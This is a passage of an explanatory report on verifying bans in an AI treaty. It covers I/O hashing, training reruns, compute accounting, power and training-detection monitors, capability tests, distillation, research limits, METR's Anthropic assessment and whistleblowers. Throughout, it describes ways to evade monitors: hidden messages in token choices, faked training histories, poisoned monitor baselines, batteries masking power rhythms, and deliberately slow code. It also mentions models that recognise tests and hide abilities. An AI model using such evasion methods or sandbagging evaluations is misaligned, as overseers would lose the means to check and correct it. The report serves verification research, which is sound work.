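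A tap on a data centre's cables could expose model weights and customers' private questions. To avoid this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would compute a hash of everything passing through the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the operator stored the data. Later, the verifier would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that could check it without showing it to the verifier.

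The operator would also want to be sure that the device sent only hashes, so an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Neither side would have to trust a processor the other had supplied.

The number of random checks needed to detect misreporting depends on the share of records the operator misreports, not on the total amount of traffic. If the operator misreports 0.1 per cent of records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If it misreports only one record in a million, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent.

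A tap at the edge of the data centre would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building or to use it from outside, but it would not stop the training itself. Somebody could still carry the weights out on a storage drive, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that the verifier also monitors the building. The device would scrub hidden messages from the timing and technical headers of the traffic, but an operator might also hide information in a chatbot's ordinary answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next token (a word or part of a word), and the choice can encode a message. If each token carried one hidden bit, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take 16 trillion tokens, or about six months at a million tokens a second. Checking that the declared model produced those answers would leave less room to hide information in them.

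Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but no working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Rerunning part of the work

A 2021 proposal called proof-of-learning introduced the idea of checking AI training by repeating parts of it. Yonadav Shavit combined this idea with chip sampling in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, so that inspectors could match saved weights found on chips against the developer's account of its training runs.

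To account for what its declared chips did, the developer keeps the code, the training data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. It gives the verifier a hash of each item before learning which parts will be checked, so it can't later change the records without the verifier noticing. The verifier then picks a segment of the training run at random, loads the weights saved at its start and runs the declared code on the declared data. The result should match the weights saved at the end of the segment.

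Suppose a developer divides a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 segments, and 5 per cent of them are false. If a verifier reruns 60 segments chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is false. This repeats 6 per cent of the work, which would occupy about 490 H100s for 90 days. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, rerunning 60 of them would occupy only about 49 H100s for the same period, and the chance of detection would be about the same because it depends on the number of segments checked, not their length. But the developer would then have to store 10,000 copies of the weights, which would take up 20,000 terabytes at two terabytes each.

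The reruns would take place in a trusted cluster, which would keep the developer's code and weights secret. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, and the developer's side controls the room around them. The developer's guards block radio signals, search people as they leave and let out only the agreed result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

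Baker and colleagues extend the method from training to inference. The operator would record prompts and answers, and the verifier would check that the declared model produced the answers. The trusted cluster could also test the model and search its training data for forbidden material.

Reruns do not always match the original exactly, even when everyone is honest. Chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences this creates can grow over many steps. The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match, which could let some cheating go undetected. Rerunning shorter segments helps because the differences have less time to grow. Using the same type of chip as the developer should help too, but if the verifier doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer, a hidden function could affect both the original run and the rerun. Imitating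 the chip in software would avoid that problem but take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

A developer could also fake a training history by constructing a series of saved weights that appears to lead to a finished model, without having done the declared training. Or it could hide a forbidden task in the code and data of a permitted one. The reruns would then match, because the developer did run that code. Researchers have proposed tests for some false histories, but Baker and colleagues list detecting deliberately deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems.

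In theory, cryptography could replace the rerun. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, so an operator could prove that it had run a certain model while keeping the weights secret. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a "hollow" model can pass some existing proofs of inference with little computation.

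### Adding up the computation

A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. To check for this, the verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done. If the leftover capacity is too small for a violation, the verifier doesn't need to know how the chips used it.

The total depends on the number of chips, their top speed, how long they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that they achieve in practice. Chips lose the rest mainly by waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Parshall gives an H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second, so the total is

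10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the operator has declared 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of permitted work, about a fifth of the total is unexplained. That is nearly six times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run in the draft treaty. But the verifier may not know the utilisation exactly, and small changes in it make a large difference:

| Utilisation | Total work (FLOP) | Unexplained work (FLOP) | Unexplained share |
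|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 28% |

The gap between the lowest and highest totals is 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator whose chips ran at 45 per cent utilisation could claim 35 per cent, declare only enough work to match that figure, and hide seven training runs at the treaty limit. To rule out even one such run, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within 1.3 percentage points, or 0.13 points with 100,000 chips.

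Unexplained capacity is also weak evidence of a violation. If the chips were idle for 17 of the 90 days because of repairs or a lack of customers, that would account for the unexplained fifth.

Reruns can narrow the range, because they show how fast the declared code runs. If the code reaches 45 per cent utilisation on the trusted cluster but reached only 35 per cent in the operator's own data centre, the operator has to explain the difference. A careful cheat would therefore write slow code, so that the rerun was slow too. The verifier would then have to estimate how fast a competent engineer could have made the code, which Baker and colleagues consider another open problem.

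### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a data centre's total FLOP might be estimated from its energy use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested this in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, but warned that it might reveal only large violations. Kimpson and colleagues have since measured how large a violation must be to be detected this way.

On an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, the most energy-intensive operations took about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip keeps. The values matter too, because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other numbers. Even when the verifier knows the format of the declared work, the energy that work uses can vary by a factor of two.

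An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the saved energy on something else. If *D* is the number of declared operations, the number of hidden operations *H* that a perfect meter would miss is at most

*H* = ((*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *D* + *E*) / *c*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, *c* is the least energy that a hidden operation needs, and *E* is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as keeping an idle chip ready. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

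In the worst case, the declared work takes 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, close to the 40 per cent in the accounting example. Hidden work could then fill all the remaining time, and the meter could not rule out any work that the chip was fast enough to do. This is an upper bound, because it combines several worst cases that may not be possible at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out a real attack, in which they ran the same number of declared operations twice, once with values that take more energy to process and once with values that take less, plus hidden work. Both runs used the same total energy, and the hidden work in the second amounted to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity.

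Other checks can lower the bound on hidden work, which starts at 116 per cent of the chip's capacity because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast. Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use reduces the bound to 34 per cent, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects energy use. No verifier can yet reliably observe the clock speed of a suspect's chip, and without it the bound stays at about 100 per cent. The bound falls to 5.9 per cent if the chip was never cold and idle and the hidden work uses at least as much energy as two realistic AI tasks that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

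Even that would be too much for a strict ban. If the same percentage applied to the 10,000 H100s, they could perform 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden computation in 90 days, more than four times the draft treaty's limit. A power meter would be more useful for finding hidden equipment. Parshall suggests comparing the meters inside a declared data centre with those on the grid, which could reveal power going to an undeclared room.

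### Telling training from inference

Some sites might be allowed to run models but not to train them. The verifier would then only have to recognise training, whatever the amount.

Training has a recognisable rhythm because the chip regularly stops processing data to update the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that these updates were the clearest sign of training. They reached 97 per cent accuracy with a sensor clamped around one H200's power cables. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, without earlier examples of the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, which mixed inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a test for the brief drop in power during an update raised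 that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Kimpson's monitor compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of permitted work. In a test on one H200, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

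An operator could corrupt those recordings by mixing in a small amount of training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It showed no sign of a fault and still recognised undisguised training when tested.

A single meter for the whole data centre would be easier to install and protect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* adapts a method from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The software divides the power recording into short slices and looks in each for a frequency that stands out. It then finds the highest-scoring path through these frequencies,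 subtracting points for sudden jumps.

In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data when the meter took at least two readings a second, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The most effective version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the software detected 87 per cent of these runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. Longer monitoring would not have detected every run, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

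Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. An operator could hide the rhythm with a battery that charged and discharged in time with the chips. The operator might have an innocent reason to install one, since fluctuating demand causes problems for the grid. The verifier could respond by putting a second meter between the battery and the chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the much larger updates that groups would need to exchange for efficient training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, at 40 per cent utilisation, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 229 days. To stop distributed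 training as well, the limit on outside connections would have to be far below the 100 megabits a second that Rahman assumed in his simulations.

### Instruments the owner has to accept

Monitoring a declared AI site would require much more of the owner than the Seabed Treaty does. Under that treaty, the observer brings its own camera, and the owner of the installation only has to leave the observer alone. Even the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a host on the Moon to admit visitors, doesn't require it to keep their equipment running after they leave. The owner of an AI site would have to install instruments around its most valuable machines, tolerate them for years and keep detailed records for the verifier.

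The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to declare their work and would let the technical body arrange reruns. It also suggests restricting the number formats that chips may use, to help distinguish AI from other computing. If inspectors could enforce this restriction, power meters would also be more useful, because the number format accounts for most of the variation in energy use.

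To guard against hidden functions and tampering, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs for the instruments. The owner could take apart a random sample of them, and the verifier could regularly inspect the seals on the rest. Precise results might require a sensor for each chip, which would mean making and checking millions of sensors. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

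A broken instrument would cause more trouble in a data centre than at sea. An observer whose camera fails above a seabed installation can lower another one, but a verifier whose sensor fails inside a data centre has to rely on the owner for access and may not know whether the failure was an accident. The draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips that nobody can adequately monitor. This gives owners a strong reason to keep the sensors working, but it also gives a rival a reason to argue that the sensors are inadequate. A site with several independent kinds of monitoring might be able to keep running while engineers replaced a faulty meter.

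## Bans that leave little physical trace

Compliance with some proposed bans depends on facts that inspectors cannot establish by measuring power use or counting chips, such as what a model can do or what a research team has learned. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to examine the model itself or rely on people who know about the work.

### What a compute limit stands in for

A limit on FLOP indirectly limits what models can do. Governments mainly worry about abilities such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. They would limit computation because more of it has generally made models more capable and because chips are easy to count. But a model's abilities also depend on its data and algorithms, and on what users add later, such as software tools or more time to work on each problem. A FLOP limit will therefore restrict some harmless models and miss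 some dangerous ones. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about every technical rule. Even if a verifier could prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a risk test, governments would need a separate analysis to tell whether the rule addressed the danger.

The alternative is to ban the abilities, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

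The bill goes further and bans systems with any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and the ban would cover use inside the company that built it.

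A ban on traits does not go out of date when algorithms improve, since it applies however little computation a model took to train. But it is hard to decide whether a model has the trait. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The sponsors may accept that result. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

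An American court could eventually decide what "greatly accelerate" means, whereas two rival governments would have no such court. Better measurements could settle a dispute between them over whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could disagree in good faith about whether a model greatly accelerated research, and the accused government would have an easy defence.

### Testing the model

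To enforce a ban on abilities, a verifier has to test a model for them, for instance in a trusted cluster that releases only the score. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the ability, unless it was trained on the answers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a model can complete a forbidden cyberattack once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 300 times have a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no successes, but an operator who later tries 10,000 times can expect about ten successes. Testers may also use the model badly. Better instructions, extra software or a little more training can bring out abilities that the tests missed. Under the American bill's phrase "can easily be modified", the verifier would also have to test every easy modification, and nobody could list them all.

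A model can also deliberately do badly on tests. Its owner might train it to hide an ability whenever a prompt looks like a test, much as Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. A model may also be able to do this without its owner's help. In a 2025 safety evaluation, a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic, included a statement that it thought it was being tested.

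If models can recognise tests and hide a forbidden ability, passing is weaker evidence that they lack it. Suppose one model in five has the ability, and the tests detect it 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes has a 2.4 per cent chance of having the ability. If models with the ability recognise the tests and hide it half the time, the tests detect only 45 per cent of them, and the chance rises to 12 per cent.

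Testers can respond by copying real conversations, or by briefly training a copy of the model on the forbidden task, which may bring out a hidden skill. Both require more access. Real conversations contain customers' private questions, and for the training, the operator must let the verifier change a copy of the weights.

### Proving which model answered

Even a perfect test would be useless if the operator submitted a harmless model and then used another one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial solution, a prototype called FlashProve. A developer first commits to a particular model and can then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given response, using a zkSNARK, a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

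Proving which model wrote a response still adds a large overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. If all of that is computation, proving every response would be infeasible for a large service, but proving one in 1,000 would add only 7 to 9.5 per cent to the operator's computing. A small sample would catch an operator that carelessly substituted another model. If a different model wrote 1 per cent of the recorded responses, 300 random demands for proof would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, as long as the operator had already committed to its records.

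The operator could still run a second model without recording its responses, so proofs of inference work only when combined with compute accounting and a search for undeclared chips.

### The same ability from less computation

The faster algorithms and data improve, the sooner they would undermine a compute limit. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an equally capable model will take 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The table shows the result for three values of *g*. The number of chips is for a 90-day run on H100s at half speed, as in the earlier examples.

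| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after five years | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | Never |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²³ | 106 | 4.2 |

The differences matter because smaller sites are harder for inspectors to find. Satellites could probably find a site with 26,000 H100s, but 3,400 is below the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably detectable, and 106 would almost fit in a shipping container. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is close to the fastest rate in the table. The estimate was uncertain, and the rate may not last, but a treaty would have to allow for progress that fast.

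The parties could lower their limits as efficiency improved, since Scher and colleagues let them change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could do that much work in six days. The exemption for small groups of chips would therefore have to shrink too, until the rules covered ordinary offices and university departments.

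### Passing abilities from model to model

Distillation is a quicker way to get the same result. A developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student may need far less computation to learn a capability from these worked examples than the teacher needed to develop it.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 73 per cent of a set of American competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's examples, and that version solved 47 per cent.

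Such training takes little computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. Training the starting model had taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule that counted all the compute in a model's history would put the student over the limit. But anyone could already download the starting model, so a cheat would not have to repeat that training or use enough chips to attract attention.

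A verifier might watch the teacher instead. The examples would come to about 4 billion tokens, which a service producing a million tokens a second generates in little more than an hour. A company could look for customers who request unusually many answers, although a customer could spread the requests over many accounts. If a government controls the teacher, there is no outside customer to look for. However, distillation is better at spreading abilities than at creating new ones, because a student seldom goes far beyond its teacher. A ban that kept the strongest teachers from being built would therefore also limit what students could learn.

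### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to slow these improvements. They also want to stop AI development before a system can automate AI research, because such a system might improve itself into a superintelligence within months or a few years. Their proposed ban on research that undermines verification would likely cover work on more efficient ways to train a model across many small sites.

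Much of this research fits below the compute limits. Sixteen H100s can run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in about 35 hours, or about 250 such experiments a year. None would need approval under the training rules, so inspectors would have to know what the experiments were for to tell whether they were banned.

The most practical objection is that forbidden and permitted research look alike. A researcher who makes a medical model cheaper to train may discover a method that works for every model. Someone studying how a model represents dangerous knowledge, in order to remove it, may learn how to make the model smarter. A narrow ban would miss such discoveries, while a broad one would stop useful work and give officials wide discretion over what scientists may study.

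Critics can also object to controlling ideas at all. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Atomic weapons were at least covered by a long-established secrecy law and understood by a small community of experts, whereas AI researchers publish openly and work in many countries.

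Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets through verification. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Readers who think the risk is far lower, or that companies can manage it, will find the research limits hard to justify.

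A research ban could still be useful even if some people broke it. It would end most publication, hiring and investment in the forbidden areas, and a secret team would lose the ideas it now borrows from thousands of other researchers. If that cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take about 11 years instead of four before a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match the 10²⁶ FLOP model in the table.

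AI agents may also make forbidden research easier to detect, because an agent that writes code and plans experiments needs chips for inference, while ideas in a scientist's head leave no record. Random checks of prompts and answers at a declared site could reveal a large automated research programme. Casar has proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly builds better AI. Reason notes that his existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so the drafters of the new bill would still have to specify how much help from AI to allow.

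### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently tried to measure that help. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR called its access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

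METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One index of test scores gave 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration.

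If a treaty had banned companies from letting AI double the pace of progress, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it. This is discouraging because Anthropic had agreed to the assessment, whereas a hostile developer could have kept a secret project out of the files and chosen which employees the inspectors met.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything confidential from the public version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the facts that show how fast a company is moving may also help a rival catch up.

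METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word. A treaty could copy this arrangement, but China would be unlikely to accept an American organisation's word about an American company, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese organisation's word about DeepSeek. Even full disclosure might not settle an argument, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

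The access did reveal things that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company thought it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

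The case also suggests that inspectors should distrust staff surveys. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a survey of staff about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Inspectors would do better with records that employees create as they work, which are harder to slant than employees' opinions about how much faster they have become.

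### Use behind closed doors

A ban on deployment has a similar problem, because the most important use of a model may take place inside the company that made it. Internal models show that progress has sped up, but Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it had not, apart from one jump. He also quotes AI forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. A rule that covered only public products would miss this internal use, which is presumably why the American bill also covers internal deployment.

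At declared sites, inspectors who sampled the recorded work would still have to judge its purpose. A request to find flaws in software looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Military users would have good reasons to withhold the context that would show which.

Small deployments could escape monitoring altogether. If a model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, 16 H100s running at 10 per cent of their top speed can produce about 16,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 320 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. Used for hacking around the clock, that many copies could do serious damage, and the draft treaty would not require anyone to monitor these chips, provided the model fitted within the memory limit.

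A deployment ban is even harder to verify when a model's weights have been openly released. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120B, and it runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. If governments later decided that such a model was too dangerous to use, they could order large cloud companies to stop running it and check that the companies had complied, but they could not confirm that every private copy was gone. The release is easy to detect because the developer announces it, but by then detection has little value. A ban on dangerous open models would therefore have to require tests before release.

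Theft causes the same problem without any announcement. The original developer may not know that someone has stolen a copy, so its declarations would be honest but incomplete.

### People who might talk

For many bans that leave little physical trace, the best evidence would come from people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods can be used to investigate ideas and intentions as well as machines. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well the methods work, because that depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they can lie.

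A whistleblower programme would give employees a protected way to report violations, and perhaps a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. An international programme might also have to offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reporting, so that an employee could reveal a violation without making the company's secrets public.

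Cappelletti reports that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the American bill, which is some reason to expect AI workers to speak up. But people who will endorse a bill in a free country may not be the people a government would choose for a secret project. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Italy and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. People may also stay silent when they face no such danger. Several foreign scientists knew that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui planned to produce babies from gene-edited embryos, and none warned the public before he announced the births in 2018.

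Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American leaders relied on his account, which he later admitted he had invented. Under an AI ban, inspectors could search for chips that an informant said were hidden, but if the accusation was about forbidden research, they might have only the informant's word against that of the accused.

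Interviews let inspectors question people who would never come forward on their own. If inspectors talk to engineers separately and ask about details such as who requested an experiment and where its results went, engineers telling a false story may contradict each other. Selecting people at random would also protect an informant, because many others would be interviewed too. However, people may refuse to speak in private, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, even abroad, but many refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the scientists probably refused out of fear rather than guilt.

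Better lie detection might help, but it would produce many false alarms, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Suppose all 1,000 engineers at a company deny knowing about a secret training run, and 10 of them are lying. A machine that flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of honest people would flag eight of the liars and 158 of the others. A government could use such results to dismiss or imprison anyone it already distrusted.

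National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host's permission or a volunteer, by recruiting agents, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project even while its more than 100,000 workers were keeping it from the public. Stolen internal messages might show what an AI research team was trying to do, which no satellite could. But other countries would find such evidence hard to check, and the methods are hostile. A state that discovers spies among its AI researchers may also restrict their contact with inspectors, particularly if it suspects that an interview was an attempt to recruit someone.

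All three methods work better when more people know the secret. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a project while it lasts, and they decide independently, a project with 500 participants has a 99 per cent chance of being exposed. Threats that cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent would reduce the chance of exposure to 39 per cent. Even without threats, a project with 20 participants has only an 18 per cent chance of being exposed. Secret projects will need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the research.
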